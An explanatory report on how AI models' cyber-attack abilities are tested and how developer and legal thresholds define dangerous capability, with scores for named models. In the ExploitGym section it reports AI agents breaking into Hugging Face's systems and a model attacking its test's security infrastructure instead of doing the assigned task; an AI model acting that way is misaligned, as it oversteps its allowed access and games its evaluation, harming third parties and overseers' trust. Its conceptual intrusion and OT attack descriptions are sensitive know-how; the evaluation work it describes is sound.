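# Single Intrusions and Infrastructure-Scale Campaigns in the Assessment of AI Cyber Capability

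## How cyberattacks unfold and how AI models are tested on them

Assessments of an AI model's cyber capability measure how far the model can attack computer systems by itself or help a person attack them. The companies that build the most advanced models, government institutes and university groups all run these assessments. The results influence who gets access to a model and what protections its developer adds.

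Most testing is at the scale of one organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs models through a simulated company network named "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. A model that completes the attack can evidently do a long, skilled job without help. The test doesn't show whether the model could help somebody black out a region, because the simulation contains no power grid and no security team trying to remove the intruder. A blackout would require access to the equipment that switches the power, some knowledge of which commands to send it, and probably the ability to do this at several sites before anyone reacted. Many of the safety rules that developers and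 lawmakers have written nonetheless concern harm on that larger scale.

An intrusion is unauthorised access to one organisation's systems, from first entry to the attacker's immediate goal there. A campaign is a series of linked intrusions or attacks, over time or across targets, with one larger aim. Infrastructure-scale harm is the disruption of services a society depends on, or economic damage in the billions of dollars. Many campaigns cause nothing close to this level of harm because the attackers only want to steal information.

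### The stages of an intrusion

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Fudan University, describes a typical intrusion into a company that has a public website. The attacker explores the site and finds a page that the company's programmers built for their own use. A programming mistake makes the server run text that visitors enter there as a command, so the attacker can now run commands on one of the company's machines.

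The web server's account usually has few rights, and antivirus software may delete the attacker's files. So the attacker looks for a way to gain administrator rights on the machine and finds a tool that the antivirus software does not recognise. The web server can also connect to machines that are not accessible from the open internet, such as an application server, a database, and the computer administrators use to reach the other machines. The attacker searches for passwords and connections that lead to these machines, moves from one to the next, and eventually controls the whole cluster. In another intrusion, the goal might be to copy customer records or collect a ransom.

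Security staff have standard names for these stages, most of them from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. Breaking in through the website is initial access, gaining the administrator's powers is privilege escalation, and moving between machines is lateral movement. Damage to systems or data is impact. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023) has fourteen such categories. Another is persistence, which Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products, describes as maintaining a foothold. Doing so for an afternoon may take little effort, but the persistence that matters for large campaigns is usable, undetected access for weeks, months or years.

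The tidy order is misleading. A real intruder loops back, tries doors that lead nowhere and starts again from a different machine.

Some of the steps depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a method of using such a flaw to gain control. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no patch exists. Once the flaw is public, it becomes a one-day and works only against organisations that have not installed the fix. A hardened target, meaning a system with current patches and strong security controls, blocks most one-days. This pushes attackers towards zero-days or towards stolen passwords, which work without a software flaw.

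### Office IT and operational technology

Everything in that example happened on office IT, the machines that hold a firm's websites, documents and accounts. Power stations, waterworks and factories also have operational technology (OT), computers that run a physical process. NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to securing OT in 2023 that gives the usual description of OT's components.

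The controller is the computer closest to the machinery. It takes readings from sensors and drives valves, breakers or motors. In repeated cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, it compares each reading with a target value, the set point, and adjusts the equipment to bring the process to that value. Operators follow the process and can change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). On a power grid, pipeline or railway, the equipment is spread over a wide area, so a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from the remote sites in one control centre, raises alarms and sends commands back. An attacker who wants a physical effect has to interfere somewhere in this chain, for example by sending a bad command or by feeding false readings to the screen, which may lead operators to do the damage themselves.

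In an office, the main concern is data, and rebooting a server is a nuisance. In a plant, human safety comes first and the process second, and owners may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology (OT) often lasts ten to fifteen or longer. OT gets patches late because the vendor and the plant must both test them, and some of it runs unsupported operating systems. In that respect OT is easier to attack, because a one-day vulnerability can stay exploitable there long after offices have patched it.

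In other respects it is harder. Many of the communication protocols are proprietary, and control engineers, not IT staff, manage the networks. NIST notes that working out the physical effects of a change often requires OT experts to talk with experts in the particular process, and an outsider cannot consult them. Process knowledge, which means understanding the physical process well enough to know which commands would cause damage, is therefore a separate skill from breaking in.

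OT systems used to be isolated more or less by default. Operators have since given up much of that isolation by connecting many of these systems to office networks, so that managers can see production figures and engineers can work remotely. NIST still recommends keeping the two networks apart, because an intruder who gets from one to the other can harm people and equipment as well as data. Its recommended measures include firewalls, one-way gateways, separate accounts for office and plant, and a buffer zone where the two sides exchange data without any traffic passing directly between them. If a utility follows this advice, an attacker who controls its office network still has to get past these defenses to reach its OT systems.

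### Forms of AI cyber test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. It measures what a model knows about attacks, but a model that can describe an attack may be unable to carry it out. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) recalled that most evaluations took this form in 2023 and that AISI decided to skip ahead to capture-the-flag tasks.

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The solver has to find and return a piece of text, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server, so a computer can mark the result. Tasks from public competitions also allow comparison with humans, because hundreds of people may have tried them. But players post their solutions online, so those solutions may be in a model's training data. Ghanem's more fundamental criticism is that the puzzles mostly involve a handful of Linux machines that can all reach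 one another, with few false trails and hardly ever a monitoring system to avoid. The solver also only has to find a secret, which is different from causing an effect in the world.

Exploit benchmarks use real software with a real flaw instead of a puzzle, and the model has to trigger the flaw or write a working exploit for it. This is much more realistic, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it still leaves out most of what an intruder does after getting in, especially lateral movement.

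To test a whole attack, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network where a person or a model can carry one out safely. The eight ranges in AgentCyberRange contain 156 machines, of which only 43 lie on a route to the goal and the rest are decoys. Some of the ranges run antivirus software, and in a few a second AI agent defends the network and reacts to noisy behaviour such as repeated failed logins. Certain machines restart at intervals, so an attacker who has not arranged a way back in loses access. This tests persistence, but only within runs of at most two hours. AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", also has ordinary IT systems along the route, so a model can fail there before it reaches the industrial part.

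Good ranges are scarce. Ghanem theorizes that the people who could build them are busy defending the real networks that a range should resemble, while most commercial ranges are built to train staff and drill one narrow skill at a time.

All of these tests measure what a model does more or less alone, but an attacker would more likely be a person using a model. In what Ghanem calls task-based probing, an expert picks a hard task and nudges the model past the points where it gets stuck. The expert may also play an unsophisticated attacker who has a goal but no plan, and ask the model for help step by step. Both exercises yield impressions rather than measurements. Uplift studies, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists among the institute's methods, measure uplift, the improvement that AI help gives an attacker over what they could do without it. In the strictest version, researchers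 randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how far the two groups get.

### Settings that change a score

A model's score on any of these tests depends heavily on the tester's choices, probably most of all on the budget, which limits the steps, the time or the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million could place such a model below a threshold that it had already passed. The cost of the larger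 budget would not deter many attackers, since an average run at 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10.

A low token cap can still be the right choice for some purposes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens and simple agent software when tracking progress over time, knowing that this understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

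Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, is the program around a model that lets it run commands, use tools and break a job into parts. In AISI's trends report, one model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of work on its agent software. The best version of the software reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unrefined version needed. Liu and colleagues run each model in its developer's own software where such software exists, which is sensible but means that each score measures the model and its software together.

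Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are filters that detect and block misuse. AISI, as a trusted tester, can switch the classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with the filters disabled and open internet access, conditions unavailable to the public, to measure the most a model can do. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs from Claude Opus 4.7's success rate because the model declined to continue for safety reasons. Counting these refusals as failures would have brought the rate closer to what an ordinary user could achieve, whereas excluding them brings it closer to what someone who had bypassed the refusals could achieve.

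A model's score depends heavily on where the attack starts. AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network because, Ghanem said, there are many ways to get in and the institute cares more about what comes next. Scores on these ranges therefore don't measure the ability to gain initial access. AgentCyberRange has a separate track for breaking into websites from outside. It also varies the hints. At the hardest level the model gets only an address, while at the easiest it learns what type of flaw to look for or which known flaws the machines have. AISI's ranges have so far had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute limits its conclusions to small, weakly defended networks.

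### Capability thresholds

To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, people compare its test results with a threshold, a stated level of capability or harm at which a developer or a law requires those safeguards. Developers write thresholds into their published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a capability threshold as a point at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and call for new mitigations.

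Those mitigations typically include tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. They also include limits on deployment, such as stronger filters or fewer customers. The common elements that METR identified in 2024 also included conditions for halting development or deployment, and a commitment to full capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model before judging it. In practice, that requires large budgets, good agent software and a model that doesn't refuse the tasks. A developer who tests with small budgets and plain software may mistakenly report that a model falls short of a threshold.

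Even a perfectly run test only approximates a real attack. Developers cannot test a model's ability to cause a blackout on a real grid, so they choose a task they can run safely, decide what score would worry them, and infer the potential harm from that score. This inference is fairly direct for database theft, because a cyber range can reproduce nearly all of the crime, but a test leaves out most of what happens in a regional blackout.

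## What scale of harm the cyber thresholds name

How much a tester has to infer depends on how the threshold is worded. Some thresholds describe a skill, such as finding zero-days without human help. Others describe a target the model can attack, such as a hardened company network or a power grid. Others give an amount of harm, in deaths, dollars or a looser term such as "severe". Most real threshold texts mix these, and of the three, harm is the one a developer can only estimate.

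### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to risks of severe harm, which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ordinary cybercrime falls far short of this. It would take about two thousand ransomware attacks costing $100 million each to cause $200 billion in damage.

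The cyber levels don't specify a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. A model reaches the High level when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is the step of an attack that most limits a given attacker. A model could remove bottlenecks by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

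A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. With tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Or, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI's stated rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

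Beside each level, OpenAI briefly states how these skills could lead to severe harm. At High, the worry is that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, it is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced this edition, describes High as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as opening unprecedented ones.

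The framework defines severe harm at infrastructure scale or beyond, but its levels concern attacks on hardened targets, and a single company can be a hardened target. A model that breaks into one well-defended law firm by a new method, instructed only to get the client files, would on a plain reading meet the second Critical condition, even if the only damage is a few lawsuits. A model that coaches a skilled crew through a regional blackout, using known flaws in old control equipment, would meet neither Critical condition, because the attack involves no zero-day or novel strategy and people direct it throughout. It might count as High if the model removed the crew's bottleneck.

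OpenAI seems to apply the phrase "critical systems" in the first condition to more than infrastructure, though the wording suggests infrastructure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the condition as covering "many well-protected systems", and OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra model met the Critical level based on exploit development, including against a browser and an operating system. One argument for the broader reading is that a flaw in a common operating system exposes hospitals and utilities along with everyone else. But under this reading, a model can be rated Critical without anyone having tested it on industrial equipment.

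### Changes to OpenAI's wording

The first edition of the framework, OpenAI (2023), had four cyber levels. A model reached Medium, the only level with a number, by making operators more productive on key tasks, for example by saving more than half of their time. High required proof-of-concept exploits for valuable flaws in hardened targets, or the ability to carry out a detailed attack plan without help. Critical required zero-day exploits "across all software projects".

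No tester could have shown that a model can exploit all software. The 2025 edition lowered the threshold to "many" critical systems, which somebody could conceivably check. Its statement of risk still concerns exploits "for all software", though OpenAI now says that these could lead to catastrophe, not that they would.

A comment in the forum discussion *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new High level vague and objected to the word "automating", because AI might give human attackers an enormous boost well before it automates their work. The commenter also thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. The objection to "automating" has some force. The definition of High begins with removing bottlenecks, which AI could do by helping humans, but both of the examples that follow are of automation, and testers looking for something concrete to measure will naturally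 measure those.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On August 18, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 conditions with their wording unchanged.

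OpenAI was still using the levels that autumn. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 OpenAI rated its new GPT-6 Cyber model Critical, where the previous cyber model had been High. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes additions such as safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. These additions change what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model, but the 2025 text appears to remain the latest published wording of the levels.

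### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. That dollar figure is at least a couple of hundred times smaller than the Preparedness Framework's figure for severe harm.

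The skills, however, are almost the same. Tier 3 repeats the two Critical conditions nearly verbatim. Tier 2 repeats the High level and adds that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same skill description as the warning sign for both a billion-dollar incident and a loss of hundreds of billions. This can make sense if the skill marks the point where very large harm becomes possible, but then the tier does not indicate how large that harm could be.

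The examples beside the tiers are more informative than the definitions, particularly about campaigns. Tier 1, the lowest, includes requests for help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice on prolonging a campaign, as long as the model contributes only known methods. Tier 2 includes running long, stealthy campaigns or short, aggressive ones. At Tier 3 the model directs a campaign by itself and adapts to hardened defences. The tier evidently depends on how much of the work the model does and how little of that work an attacker could have copied from public sources, rather than on the number of victims.

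When OpenAI published this document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company also warns that the document and the framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a statement that a model is "below the threshold" needs to specify which threshold.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it when it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The level doesn't specify an exploit, a degree of autonomy, a type of target, a casualty count or a dollar figure. Google measures uplift against a world with no generative AI, so a model could reach the level even if a competitor's public model were just as useful to attackers. Google does consider competing models when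 it decides whether a release is acceptable.

Google says it derives such levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of them. Oddly, the published cyber level describes the harm at the end of the path but omits the capabilities. Google's "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a level, presumably test for those capabilities. Google also sets alert thresholds, which *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes as marginally below each critical level.

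Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions in the previous edition to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The April 2026 edition added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. Google defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for cyber. There is therefore no cyber level specifically for a model that makes million-dollar intrusions much easier. Rijo found in late September 2026 that the April edition was still the newest.

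Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the 2025 edition that METR lists in its comparison, had no cyber threshold of this kind. It listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation and described them mostly in terms of skill. The concern was that a model could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days, writing complex malware, or conducting extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to testing for these abilities, but no cyber result would by itself have moved a model to a higher safety level. The company has since rewritten the policy.

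In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes, worked back to scenarios that could produce them, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The three cyber outcomes were the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice; the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them; and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

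Only the item on fraud is clearly worded as harm. Although Meta called all of them outcomes, the compromise of a corporate network is an intrusion, and whether it becomes a catastrophe depends on which corporation it is and what the intruder does next. The word "uniquely" adds a requirement unrelated to scale, which is evidence that attackers could not do the same with other tools.

### The EU code and the California laws

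Legislators have mostly written their texts in terms of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offence as one of four specified systemic risks. The entry covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems such as infrastructure, by greatly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or greatly increasing the impact of offensive operations. OpenAI reproduces most of the entry in its Frontier Governance Framework. The entry sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so its threshold depends mostly on how "large-scale" is interpreted. Under other parts of the code, developers define their own measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, which leaves companies to decide which capabilities could lead to the harm.

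California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, which for cyber is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

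Each of those qualifications narrows the definition. A criminal group that uses a model as an adviser but makes its own decisions appears to fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it does. Two hundred separate $10 million thefts add up to $2 billion, but a campaign of that kind may not be a single incident. A blackout's largest cost may be lost business, which may not count as damage to property. Courts or regulators might read the terms more generously. The law also lets developers set the capability thresholds, and large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

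SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to describing an infrastructure attack. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The definition explicitly covered both a single attack and a series of attacks. SB 53 dropped the infrastructure requirement, doubled the dollar figure and, for cyberattacks, no longer covered models that only instruct a human attacker.

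The table gives the operative wording of each text. Quotation marks show exact words and the rest is paraphrase.

| Text | Operative wording | Type of wording | Scale implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" | Harm | National or larger |
| Same: High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Skill, with "reasonably hardened targets" | Many ordinary intrusions |
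| Same: Critical, exploits | Zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Skill and target | Many products; no attack necessary |
| Same: Critical, whole attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Skill and target | One intrusion could suffice |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: risk definition | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" | Harm | One very large incident |
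| Same: Tier 2 | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Skill and type of attacker | Many intrusions, or a campaign |
| Same: Tier 3 | Both Critical conditions, nearly verbatim | Skill and target | As for Critical |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm | Severe, by any route |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (superseded) | Enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Mostly skill | Intrusion or campaign; no formal threshold |
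| Meta's framework, 2025 | Compromise of a well-protected corporate network; zero-days in popular software; widespread losses from fraud | Target, skill and harm respectively | From one intrusion to an economy |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Harm and target, without figures | Campaign or infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss | Harm, limited to unsupervised attacks | One very large incident |
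| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million from attacks on critical infrastructure | Harm and target | Infrastructure, including a series of attacks |

### What a tester would have to show

The exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical level is the easiest of the demanding conditions to test. The tester gives the model current, patched software and a budget, then counts the working exploits it produces without human intervention. Someone must still decide how many systems are "many" and which ones are critical. A single exploit against a browser, however brilliant, should not satisfy a condition that covers all severity levels across many systems.

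Testing the condition about whole attacks also requires a realistic, hardened network, preferably with defenders who react, unlike AISI's ranges. A reviewer must know published attacks well enough to judge whether the model's strategy was novel. The condition allows the tester to give the model only a high-level goal, not a detailed plan.

Google words its level in terms of harm, so applying it requires an estimate of the harm a model would add. If attackers make n serious attempts a year on a service, each succeeds with probability p, and each success causes a loss L, the expected annual loss is n × p × L. A model's contribution is the difference between the expected loss with and without the model. As an invented example, ten attempts a year on a regional grid, with a 1% chance of success and a loss of $5 billion per success, give an expected annual loss of $500 million. If AI help doubles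 the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $1 billion. If it also draws in new attackers, raising attempts to thirty a year, the expected loss rises to $3 billion.

Testing can inform p, but only for the stages it covers. The number of attempts depends on who wants to attack a grid and what deters them, and the loss depends on how long the power stays out, so neither is a property of the model. Two careful teams could run the same tests and agree on every score, yet disagree about whether the model had reached Google's level because one expected many more attackers.

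The definition in SB 53 would require a causal chain from the model to a single incident of the required size. Before the incident, a developer can only argue that such a chain is foreseeable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends building that argument from detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. The developer can then look for the bottlenecks where AI help would matter and test the model on those. This is probably the most defensible way to decide which skills to test for a given harm, though the results depend on every assumption in the scenario.

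### Why a developer may prefer a testable skill

A capability qualifies for the main categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. The harm must also be plausible, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of these categories, even though few would argue that a nuclear attack is less severe than a cyberattack. One reason was that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

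The pace of releases is another reason. OpenAI wants automated tests that it can run on every covered model, with scores set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. Estimating the economic damage for each release would be slow, and the estimates would be easy to dispute. Models also gain a skill before anyone uses it to cause harm, so a developer that waited for evidence of billion-dollar losses would add safeguards too late to prevent the attack.

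Another, less flattering reason is that a developer has more control over a skill test. It chooses the benchmark, the score and how much effort goes into getting the best performance from the model. But a threshold worded in terms of harm isn't necessarily stricter, because it gives the developer plenty of room to argue that the harm is unlikely. An outsider can rerun an exploit test and show that the company was wrong, but a private estimate of expected harm is much harder to refute.

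OpenAI regards the result of any one-time evaluation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. Its Frontier Governance Framework adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a strong score does not prove that it has. These positions are in tension, because a lower bound is weak evidence for ruling anything out. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. That policy determines which safeguards apply, but not whether a model that passes the exploit tests could also cause the harm in the footnote, which depends on what large attacks require.

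## Tests of a single intrusion

Testers usually check a model's skill on one target at a time, which may be a puzzle on a single server, a piece of real software or a simulated company. A single run on the hardest simulated companies can take a model more than a day.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four difficulty levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It gives recent models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones, and averages the results over five runs. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

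OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well a few weeks later. Digital Today, a Korean technology site relaying another outlet's summary of AISI's findings, reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point lead is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between the two published figures for Mythos Preview, so it is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking. According to the same summary, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without its source code. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours.

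### Time horizons

AISI's main measure of progress, the time horizon, is also expressed in human working time. It is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI calculates it from a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and website exploitation. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the relationship between a model's success rate and task length to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

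Suppose a model solves 95% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, even though it sometimes solves much longer tasks and may finish them in only a few minutes. AISI put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, with its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which would make the horizon 2.8 times longer each year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The February estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's figures for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, though few models go into either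 curve.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it takes about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. Mythos Preview, announced about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

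The suite can no longer measure such models. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80%, a tester needs some tasks that the model often fails. If it solves nearly everything, the tester can tell that its horizon is long but can put almost no upper limit on it, so the error bars for these two models stretch far upwards. AISI also cannot tell which of the two is better on long tasks, or how quickly either would become unreliable on a job that takes a person a week.

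AISI found that without the token cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. But with the cap, a long horizon partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens, which may not matter to an attacker who can pay for more.

The human times are also least reliable for the six longest tasks, where they matter most, because AISI timed few people on them. And a task that takes a person a long time isn't necessarily hard for a model. Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level puzzles but never failed the longest tasks, though AISI tested a newer version of the model on the longest tasks, which could partly explain the difference.

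### Exploit benchmarks

ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities in real software. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

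On the new set, Astra achieved arbitrary code execution (making a program run any code the attacker chooses) much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays the launch figures, reports a score of 39.0% for Astra.

The fall from 100% to 39% has at least two possible causes. Astra may have memorized solutions to the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how well Astra could exploit a one-day in the weeks after it becomes public. The figure is rough because the set has only 20 flaws, so a single flaw moves the score by five points.

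Although the benchmark concerns known flaws, Astra found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits in which each one makes the next possible. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Although incidental to the test, these discoveries are better evidence about Astra's ability to find flaws than its score is.

Tests with another benchmark, ExploitGym, have shown that a model may try to pass without doing the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were running it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later used ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulated environment to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of developing the assigned exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and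 Astra did so in none. An automatic marker that checks only the final answer could credit a model with an exploit it never wrote. Taking the shortcut is also evidence of skill, but of a different skill from exploit development.

### Irregular's tests of Astra

ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, does not do this in its FrontierCyber suite. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that the tester can verify. Nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route, so the model may have to find a new vulnerability, or may be able to use a known one that the particular set-up leaves open.

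According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which makes both models, and these are the company's own figures.

Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard; Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's labels evidently don't match what models find difficult. This weakens any conclusion that depends on the labels, such as "Astra can do Hard tasks". Neither model solved an Elite challenge, though, which suggests that the Elite label does mark something different.

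Irregular describes three of Astra's zero-days in general terms, and they vary a lot in seriousness. One, in a widely used open-source database, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands with the database program's rights. An attacker could use it to get into an organisation or steal the data. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. The third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

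CyScenarioBench, Irregular's other large suite, has ten scenarios in which the model must carry an operation through several stages and recover when a stage fails. Astra had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

Those two figures for Astra matter to different attackers. If every scenario had the average success rate and attempts were independent, Astra would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and Sol a 61% chance. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore gain less from the better model than the averages suggest. In a live network, a failed attempt may alert the security team and end the operation, so the first-try success rate matters more.

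Irregular also has a suite of 22 short tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Sol had already averaged 94% on the suite's simulated network attacks and 85% on its vulnerability research, so it is hard to tell from Astra's 100% on both how much better it is. Astra scored about the same as Sol on avoiding detection.

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is in tension with OpenAI's conclusion about the same model.

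### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones requires a model to complete 32 steps in sequence. If a model completed each step with probability p and a single failure ended the attempt, its chance of finishing would be p³². A model that was 90% reliable at each step would finish about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need to be about 96% reliable. The odds are better in a real run because the model can back up and try again. But errors can still compound across steps, so a model with excellent scores on separate puzzles may fail to finish a range.

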